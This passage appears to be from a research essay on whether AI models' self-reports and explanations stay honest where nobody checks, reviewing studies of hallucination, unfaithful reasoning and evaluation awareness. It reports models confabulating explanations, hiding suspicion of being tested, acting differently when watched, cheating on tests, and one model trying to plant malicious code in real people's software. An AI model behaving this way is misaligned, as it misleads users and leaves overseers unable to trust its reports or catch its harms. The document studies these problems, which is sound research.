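The evidence about factual questions is older and more systematic. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models from several families. Early models often avoided questions, while larger models with more training to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers much more often. Human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions. However easy the questions were, the models still made some errors, and people could not reliably spot them.

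The finding about supervisors is the most relevant here because it measures the errors people fail to catch, but the models tested are now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these were anecdotes, and both models have long been superseded. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience shows that a highly capable model can decline questions, so the pattern Zhou and colleagues found reflects how developers trained models at the time rather than a necessary result of scale.

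More recent work finds that size reduces some errors more than others. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on programming requests that they should have rejected. On requests for something theoretically impossible, the hallucination rate fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. On requests involving plausible but nonexistent items, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Even the largest models invented details for 85% of the nonexistent software packages attributed to two widely used collections. In the cleanest comparison, between two gpt-oss models that differ mainly in size, both had an overall hallucination rate of 46%.

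Missing knowledge may explain these results better than relocation does. A model can work out that a request is theoretically impossible, but whether a package exists is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. The claim is also easy to check, because anyone can look up the package's name. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about nonexistent concepts, found that larger Qwen 3 models generally abstained more, up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model hallucinated substantially more. The largest Llama 3 model showed a similar jump.

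### Errors when the right answer is available

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it assigned substantial probability to the right one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the probabilities that Qwen and Llama models assigned to the first token of a short answer. In one example, the right answer was St. Basil's Cathedral. The model gave about 0.50 total probability to tokens that could begin a correct name, but split it mainly among "Saint", "St" and "C". The single most likely token was "Mos", at 0.31, so the model began a wrong answer.

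Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the possible openings of the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. The table shows the smallest and largest instruction-trained models in each family. Each model answered 3,000 questions. The last column gives the number of commitment failures in which even the first token was wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | First token wrong |
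|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 170 |

The larger models made fewer errors in total but more commitment failures. This matches the stronger version of the relocation account, in which one kind of error grows while the total falls. But most commitment failures began with a correct token and then went wrong, as when a model answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model gave "Adam Smith" a high probability. The last column gives clearer cases, which are far fewer, at 6% of the errors for the largest Qwen model and 10% for the largest Llama.

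In those clearer cases, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In versions without instruction training, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Greater confidence in wrong answers therefore seems to come from size and instruction training together, which supports the training account's view of the cause. This greater confidence would make the remaining errors harder to spot for a user who relies on it. All these studies concern facts people can look up, so they support the relocation account of self-reports only by analogy.

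### Sarkar's stronger claim

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanations of its own output have no grounding. A model asked to explain an answer predicts the explanation the same way it predicted the answer. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced the answer. If the model cannot access this information, its explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer but doesn't remove the problem. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to explain.

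One of Sarkar's examples shows the harm a model's false claims about its own output can do. Two New York lawyers submitted a legal brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it gave false confidence in the citation by replying that the case was real and appeared in legal databases.

Sarkar's claim covers every explanation of this kind, whether or not anybody checks it. If it is right, a larger model or better training would make no difference. On this view, checks might lead a model to give true explanations, but they would be true in the way that a memorized description of its architecture is true. On the relocation account, checks can produce grounded reports, but there is no pressure to produce them where nobody checks. A single clear case of a grounded explanation would refute Sarkar's claim but not the relocation account.

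Sarkar's argument is weakest in its premise that a model has no access to how it produced an answer. When a transformer writes an explanation, it can draw on both the earlier text and the intermediate results it computed while processing that text. Some information about how it reached the answer is therefore available in principle, but experiments have to establish whether models use it. Sarkar also cites studies in which models explained their outputs badly, but failures in the models of that time do not show that success is impossible.

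### Could honesty spread to unchecked claims?

The main reply to the relocation account is that a model may learn honesty from the claims developers check and apply it to the rest. Christiano and colleagues themselves considered this plausible at first sight. The predictor already has to represent what happens in the vault, so the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that representation into words. Likewise, a coding model that learns to read its log before reporting on tests might read it before making any other claim about its work.

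A model also often can't predict which of its claims somebody will check, so being accurate everywhere may be safer than guessing. This applies to a model that is honest only when it predicts a check, but not to a human simulator, which always gives the answer people would believe, whether or not anyone is checking.

Developers can train against the simulator by using cases where they know the truth but an ordinary observer would not. In the vault example, a person could plan the tampering and then label the video. For self-reports, researchers could plant a hint or an internal state and reward the model for reporting it. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would penalize a reporter that imitates the ordinary observer, but they object that training could still produce one that imitates a better-informed person, who would also miss whatever no human understands.

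Some unchecked claims also get checked later. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) accepts that in most fields, later research or real-world events often reveal errors that nobody caught at first. It argues that AI alignment research is an exception, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

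Greenblatt's observations give the reply some support, since the models usually told the truth when he asked them directly. This suggests training could teach them to volunteer information they already give on request. He also thinks general methods for extending good behavior to new tasks would probably solve most of the problem, provided models are not secretly working against their developers. But he asked about work whose results he could inspect. Developers cannot check claims about feelings in the same way, so honesty about feelings would have to come entirely from training on other claims.

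## What each account predicts, and how a test could tell them apart

A developer can measure a steep fall in false self-reports while the model's users meet almost as many as before. A short formula shows how. Suppose somebody checks a share p of a model's self-reports. If c is the error rate on these checked claims and u is the error rate on unchecked ones, the total error rate is

E = p·c + (1 − p)·u

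A claim counts as checked only if the check could expose an error, which here means a confabulated self-report. A grader who reads a model's account of how it did a sum, but has no way to judge whether the account is accurate, has not checked it.

In an invented example, somebody checks half of a model's claims, and the error rate is 20% in both halves. Better training then cuts errors on checked claims to 2% but leaves unchecked claims at 20%, so the total error rate falls to 11%. Next, models take on longer work, and people check only a fifth of the claims. The total rises to 16.4%, though the rate that developers measure is still 2%. The table adds three more invented cases.

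| Invented case | p | c | u | E | Share of errors in unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Checked errors fall | 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 11% | 91% |
| Checked errors fall, work gets longer | 0.2 | 2% | 20% | 16.4% | 98% |
| Checked errors fall, unchecked errors rise | 0.5 | 2% | 30% | 16% | 94% |
| Honesty spreads | 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 3.5% | 71% |
| Honesty spreads, work gets longer | 0.2 | 2% | 5% | 4.4% | 91% |

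### What "relocation" can mean

In the mildest case, u stays constant while c falls. "Relocation" describes this only loosely, since no errors have moved. Total errors have nearly halved, but nine in ten of those that remain are in claims that nobody checks.

In a stronger version, u rises, for instance because models' reports become more persuasive. Even then, the total may fall. In the example, u would have to reach 38% for the model to be as unreliable overall as it was at the start.

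The checked share, p, can also shrink while c and u stay the same. When a model answers one question, it makes a few claims, and the user may check them all. After a day of programming, it might report on hundreds of steps, and the user will probably check only a handful. Persuasive models could also lower p, because a claim no longer counts as checked once the grader misses its errors.

The formula can be rearranged as E = u − p(u − c), so honesty on checked claims lowers the total error rate by p times the gap between the two error rates. With the example's gap of 18 points, the reduction is 9 points when p is 0.5 and 3.6 points when p is 0.2. A falling p can therefore erase the gain, but it can't push the total above u. A user can still get more false statements, because longer work produces more claims. If the starting model made 10 self-reports per task and the later one makes 40, the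 number of errors per task rises from 2 to about 6.6.

A fall in p is bad news for users, but it isn't evidence against the training account, because p depends on how much of the models' work people look at and the account is only about how models behave. The accounts differ on u.

### Where the accounts agree

Both accounts predict that c will fall when developers reward true reports and penalize false ones. The total could also fall under either account, so a better score on a known benchmark or a general impression that models have become more honest would not distinguish them.

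Supporters of both accounts also agree that incentives matter, and that honesty may not appear where nothing rewards it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest in *Strangers to Themselves* that models might describe their own behavior poorly because neither pretraining nor training on human preferences rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. If so, supporters of either account would expect a high error rate on such descriptions. That result would count only against the view that capability alone is enough.

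The accounts differ mainly in what they predict for u after developers train a model to be honest on checked claims. On the training account, u falls too, because much of that honesty spreads to unchecked claims. On the relocation account, u stays the same or rises.

We can measure this by dividing the fall in u by the fall in c. In the table, c falls by 18 points, so the ratio is about 0.8 where u falls from 20% to 5%, zero where u doesn't change, and about −0.6 where u rises to 30%. Neither account predicts an exact ratio, and both sides could claim success with a ratio of 0.3, so experimenters would need to agree on a threshold before seeing the results.

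### Choosing the claims after training ends

Measuring u is awkward because someone has to check claims that would otherwise go unchecked. If developers know in advance which claims will be checked, they can train the model on them, and the test measures c instead.

A cheating test shows the difficulty, although it didn't measure self-reports. According to the AI news site Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempted models to cheat on hard problems, under conditions much like those behind a known security incident. Ryan Greenblatt, whose experience with Claude the previous section described, found the drop from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to almost nothing in Astra discouraging. He called it "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviors without changing the drives behind them. The score doesn't show whether he is right, because a model would score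 zero whether its developer had solved the general problem or fixed only the known failure.

Testers should freeze the model before choosing the report types, ideally by drawing them at random from a long list that the developer hasn't seen. The list should include types closely and distantly related to the claims used in training. If a developer trained a model to report test results truthfully, a closely related type would be its account of which files it edited, and a distantly related one would be its reasons for preferring one design to another. If the model were honest only in the closely related reports, that would be a poor result for the training account.

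Blandfort and Pawar used a similar safeguard on their own analysis. They asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, and split most of the material into a development part and a frozen test part. They tuned their questions on the development part, wrote down their final claims, and then scored the test part once. This exposed at least one apparent result that did not hold up. On two evaluations in the development part, models' predictions seemed to fit their own behavior better than other models' behavior, but in the test part the advantage was −0.11 on one and +0.03 on the other. However, all nine evaluations were public, so the safeguard could not rule out that developers had trained models on them.

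Any test of u should also include a control from their study. They asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared the accuracy of the two sets of answers. Without this control, a fall in u could reflect better guesses about assistants rather than more grounded reports.

### Holding post-training and difficulty fixed

To isolate the effect of size on u, experimenters need models that differ in size but had identical post-training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined successive training checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 and found signs that its explanations may become more faithful throughout post-training. If the larger models had also received more post-training, a reader could mistake its effect for an effect of size.

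The series would be more informative with two versions of each model, one trained to be honest on a set of checked claims and one without that training. The difference in u between the versions would show how far honesty spread at that size. The training account predicts that this difference will persist or grow in larger models. The relocation account predicts that it will stay near zero, or turn negative as larger models get better at telling which claims are checked.

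A test should also control for task difficulty, because a model that fails less often has fewer failures to misreport. Suppose an older model fails at 40 tasks in 100 and claims success on 20 of those, while a newer one fails at 10 and claims success on 5. The newer model makes three-quarters fewer false claims, but both models misreport half of their failures. For a fair comparison, each model should get tasks that it completes about half the time, and the measure should be false reports per failure. Greenblatt attached a similar condition to his forecasts.

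Harder tasks tend to be harder to check. If a newer model is given tasks that are both longer and vaguer, either change could cause a rise in false reports. Experimenters could limit this problem by comparing difficult tasks that have a definite result, such as writing a program that must pass hidden tests, with equally difficult tasks that don't.

### Taking the truth from inside the network

Researchers can check a model's claims about finished work against a log, but they have to check its claims about its reasons and internal states against the network itself. Claims of this second kind are the hardest for developers to check during training, so the relocation account most needs testing on them.

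Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview suggests how such a test might work. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity, indicated that in about 29% of transcripts the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. An experimenter could ask the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test and compare its answers with the readings. A better experiment would also artificially strengthen or weaken the suspicion and check whether the answers changed to match.

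Readings of internal activity can also be wrong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that probes, simple detectors that researchers train on a network's activity, may respond to a prompt's format instead of the state they are supposed to detect. Experimenters would also have to keep the readings out of training. Once a developer rewards a model for agreeing with them, the model's claims about that state become checked claims, and the test no longer provides evidence about unchecked ones.

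### Results that would count against each account

The training account would be seriously weakened if developers trained a capable model to be honest on many kinds of checked claims and its error rate on late-chosen kinds did not change, with the tasks as hard for it as before. A flat u across a series of model sizes without honesty training would weaken the account less. That result would refute the view that capability is enough, but Kalai and colleagues, who blame incentives, would expect it.

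The relocation account would fail if u fell nearly as far as c, including on distant report types, and if changes inside the network showed that the new reports were grounded. If u held steady, the claim that unchecked errors grow would be wrong, but the milder version could still be right.

Supporters of either account could explain away a result that contradicts it. Those who hold the training account could say that the honesty training was too narrow, and those who hold the relocation account could say that the supposedly unchecked claims had resembled checked ones all along. Both replies might be true. To prevent people from using them to dismiss any result, the developer would have to publish which claims its training covered, and both sides would have to say before the test which of the remaining claims they consider different enough from those to be a fair test.

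### Tests that lose their signal

Many tests of faithfulness depend on a model making an error, either by following a misleading hint that its explanation doesn't mention or by making a mistake in its written reasoning. More capable models follow fewer misleading hints and make fewer mistakes, so these tests have fewer errors to examine. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

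When a hint changes fewer of a model's answers, we can estimate less precisely how often the model's explanations mention the hint. Suppose a hint changes an older model's answer on 300 of 1,000 questions, and the explanation mentions the hint in 120 of those cases. The observed rate is 40%, and the true rate is probably between 34% and 46%. If the hint changes a newer model's answer on only 10 questions, and the explanation mentions it in 4, the observed rate is again 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. Those 10 questions are also likely to be unusual, so even a precise rate might not apply to the model's other explanations.

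As the signal fades, the number of detected confabulations falls whether or not explanations have become more faithful. A reader who sees only that number will take the drop as evidence for the training account, though it may have come entirely from models becoming harder to mislead.

Blandfort and Pawar met a similar problem with predictions of behavior. In some evaluations, several frontier models hardly varied their behavior across situations, for instance because they almost never misbehaved, which left little to predict. The researchers therefore estimated, for each model and evaluation, the best score a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. They then dropped the cases in which the behavior was too noisy or too constant to rank the situations. Otherwise, a low score could have meant either that the model lacked self-knowledge or that there was little to predict.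 This method excludes the safest models from some of the comparisons.

Another solution is to measure how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers. Mayne and colleagues measure this as simulatability gain. They change ordinary facts in a question, such as a patient's age. Even a flawless model should change some of its answers when relevant facts change, so observers will still have changes to predict as models improve. However, this test covers a model's reasons for its decisions, not its claims about finished work. To test those claims, researchers can match tasks to each model's ability so that it still has failures to report.

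### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is the harder obstacle, because a model that is honest only when it expects a check could pass a test of unchecked claims by recognizing the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered whether it was in an evaluation. It did so in 96% of runs in one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Considering the possibility does not mean that the model concluded it was being evaluated or acted on that possibility.

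If a model recognizes a share a of the tests and treats its claims there as checked, experimenters will measure a·c + (1 − a)·u instead of u. With c at 2%, u at 20% and a at 0.8, they would get 5.6%. That is close to the 5% in the invented case where honesty spreads, even though honesty has not spread here. This distortion applies only to models that adjust to checks, and a human simulator does not adjust to them.

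Models also seem to recognize tests better as they become more capable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research that found this ability growing with size in families of open models, so it could especially distort the size series by making the larger models look more honest. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like over 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

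How often a model spontaneously mentions being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognizes a test. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned an evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, however, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Counting only the spontaneous remarks would have suggested that awareness was falling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a useful check, which is to compare how often a model mentions tests during evaluations and during real use. It adds that a model's silence doesn't show that it is unaware.

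A model's statement that it is in a test is also a self-report, and it can be confabulated. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real, uninvolved people. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the episode. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The stated belief may therefore have been an excuse, much like the imaginary time limits that Greenblatt's models cited. Researchers who discard every run in which a model says it is in a test could be discarding real failures.

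Experts already disagree about how to interpret results from models like these. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Transformer reports that the evaluator Apollo Research did not consider GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested.

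Internal readings help, but they don't yet show how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the readings connected the model's belief that it was being tested to some choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how the belief changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

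Models that are aware of being tested don't always behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test they are in. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the company had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If the same holds for self-reports, tests could rank models correctly by honesty even if the measured error rates were wrong. That would help with a size series, which depends on the ranking, but much less with the ratio of the fall in u to the fall in c.

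Researchers can also try to directly change a model's belief that it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only during evaluations. When researchers altered its internal activity to resemble that of real use, it added fewer hints. The same technique could show whether a model's self-reports become less truthful when it no longer believes anyone is checking, though earlier experiments found that the size and direction of such effects vary between models.

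Experimenters can avoid staging a test by sampling reports from ordinary use and comparing them with the logs. The model will have written each report before anyone chose it for checking. OpenAI compares several models on the same work by having them continue real conversations with identifying details removed. But it has to simulate the responses of any tools the models use, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. Sampling finished sessions avoids that problem, but it compares models on different tasks and covers only claims that can be checked against a log. To check claims about reasons and internal states, a developer would have to record the network's activity during live sessions, which outside researchers cannot do with a model they reach only through the company's servers.

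## Do larger models explain their decisions more faithfully?

Larger models explain their decisions more faithfully than very small ones, but the improvement levels off at a modest model size. Raters can rarely tell whether these explanations are true, so they are mostly unchecked claims. The trend with size is evidence about the error rate on such claims, which is where the training and relocation accounts differ. Early tests suggested that explanations became less faithful as models grew.

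### Hints and truncated reasoning

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted biases in prompts and checked whether models mentioned them. The models wrote out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was A. The biases influenced the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for them. In a post about the work, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin wrote that models can "confabulate plausible explanations" for their predictions.

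Reasoning models do better on such tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) examined cases where a cue in the prompt had influenced a model's answer to an exam question. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. This comparison tests the effect of training rather than size. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that reward models, which score outputs during training, make explanations less faithful.

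The measured rate at which a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and cites 39% from an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. It suggests the difference may come from its more explicit hints, changes to the model since the earlier study, and an automated judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Since the rates for this one model are 39%, 59% and 75%, a higher rate for a newer model means little unless the same researchers tested both in the same way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises another problem, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

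In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the reasoning to reach its answer. In a model with 175 billion parameters, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

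Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often reasoning changed their answers. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

The test measures whether a model needs its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning is true, so this result supports the relocation account less than it appears to. A large model may reach the answer to an easy question immediately, and the reason it then writes may still be the real one. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful.

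In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) found a similar pattern in some open models, but also a flaw in the measure. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks unfaithful. To correct for this, they divided each model's unfaithfulness score by how often it kept the same letter when they shuffled the options. The corrected score rose with accuracy, which explained 74% of its variation.

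With four options, a model that always answers correctly picks the same letter after a shuffle only a quarter of the time, so its score is 1/0.25 = 4. A model that guesses at random scores 0.25/0.25 = 1. The accurate model therefore looks four times as unfaithful, regardless of its reasoning.

### Inserting a word into the question

Newer tests, called counterfactual tests, change a question slightly and compare the model's answers to the two versions. The aim is to check whether the model's explanation names what its answer depended on, which an explanation can do even if the model wrote it after answering. These tests can still be used when models no longer follow misleading hints.

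The simplest version inserts a word. In one example, researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning the text didn't settle the matter. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability to the man being outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, and it didn't mention "greyish".

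Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model could get a perfect score on the simple test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since that would mention every inserted word. A better measure also has to count mentions of words that made no difference.

One such measure is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a model's explanations mention 60% of the inserted words that changed its answer and 20% of those that didn't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation is 0.41. If only 1.4% do, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B on one dataset, it is 0.12. The explanations are equally informative in both cases, so the correlation could mislead anyone comparing models that change their answers at different rates.

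Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a measure called F-AUROC. They ask for explanations of several lengths, plot the two percentages for each length, and take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. With a single length, the model in the example would score (1 + 0.60 − 0.20)/2 = 0.70, and a model that repeated the question would score 0.5.

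Researchers tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, with 20,000 insertions on each of three sets of language and common-sense questions. Larger models scored higher on F-AUROC, a measure of faithfulness, than smaller models in the same family, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the questions. This is the broadest evidence that larger models explain their decisions more faithfully.

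Siegel and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of this measure. On common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reason is probably also the one people find plausible, so a human simulator, which gives the explanation people expect, would score well too. They warn that models trained to score well on such measures while also pleasing human raters could learn to explain themselves faithfully except where people would disapprove of the real reason.

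### How much an explanation helps an observer

Mayne and colleagues use more realistic changes to the question in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short descriptions based on seven datasets and asked them to make a yes-or-no prediction or choose between two outcomes, and to explain their answers. For example, a model might have to predict whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave a company, or choose which group a self-driving car should spare.

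For each of 7,000 questions, the researchers found a similar one. In six of the datasets, it was another record that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw the original question, the tested model's answer and the new question, and predicted the model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

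gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. For Qwen 3 32B, the observers' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, which is just over 10 of a possible 28.8 points, so the gain was about 36%. The gain would be 100% if the explanations made prediction perfect, and negative if they made it worse.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. The table shows ten of these models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. All figures are percentages.

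| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
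| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with each increase in model size, from 11% to 16%, 24%, 29%, 34% and 36%. In Gemma 3, all the improvement came between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model had the highest gain of all 18 models, at 36.5%, and the two larger Gemma models scored slightly lower. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a higher gain than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus.

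Mayne and colleagues conclude that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of capability. More reasoning before the answer raised the gain slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had no clear effect for GPT-5.2.

### When every observer is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations was 13% to 15% for the smallest models and roughly 6% to 9% for the larger ones. Among the larger models, the rate didn't consistently fall with size. Opus 4.5 had a lower rate than Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than Gemini 3 Flash.

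One example is a version of the trolley problem. A self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it will kill four men if it continues straight or four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. The stated principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

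Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women, which suggests that gender influenced the model, although one pair of questions can't prove it. The principle it gave as its explanation was respectable but didn't determine the answer. The relocation account predicts this kind of failure, because a reader who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

Explanations were also least useful on the trolley problems as a whole, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on the diabetes questions. For all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models, the explanations made the observers' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on questions designed to expose social bias, and found gains of only 9% and 3%. People have strong views about which reasons are acceptable in these areas, so a model might learn to give acceptable reasons instead of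 its real ones.

The other datasets fit this interpretation less well. The changes that made misleading explanations more common mostly involved ordinary features of the task. In the breast cancer questions, misleading explanations were 1.8 times as common when the change involved radiation therapy. In the income questions, changes in education and occupation mattered, but changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. The misleading explanations seemed to come from models' trouble describing how they used complicated information, rather than from a general habit of concealing prejudice.

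The trolley problems also show a weakness in the measure. GPT-5.2 once wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily, and only because the question required a choice. That may have been an honest account, but it earns no credit because it gives an observer no basis for prediction.

### Explanations written by other models

An explanation might help an observer only because it is a sensible argument for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

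| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family. Some of this advantage may come from the models' access to their written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models wrote none and still had a small one. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access.

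The substitute explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, although their writers had no access to the tested model's workings. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that a model's explanations are grounded in how it works. Larger models may make decisions in more conventional ways, so that conventional explanations fit them better. Explanations could then become more accurate with size without drawing any more on the process they describe.

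### Asking a model to change its own answer

Researchers can also ask a model to edit a question so that its own answer would change, then give it the edited question in a new conversation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models this way. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another.

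Larger models were much better at changing their own answers. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points on average. This can't continue for long, because the roughly six doublings between the smallest and largest models already add up to more than 70 points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the right answer.

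In one condition, the model had to identify the main reasons for its answer before editing the text. Its edits became smaller and matched the human annotations more closely, but they changed its answer less often, which made them less faithful as explanations. A reader who judged explanations by how human they seemed would have preferred these. If raters reward such explanations, training could produce the persuasive errors that the relocation account describes, though Kalyvas and colleagues tested only prompts, not training.

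*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test and found that more capable models did no better. The researchers asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3, to make predictions such as whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. Each dataset was small enough to collect a model's answer for every possible combination of features, so the researchers knew exactly the smallest change that would alter the answer.

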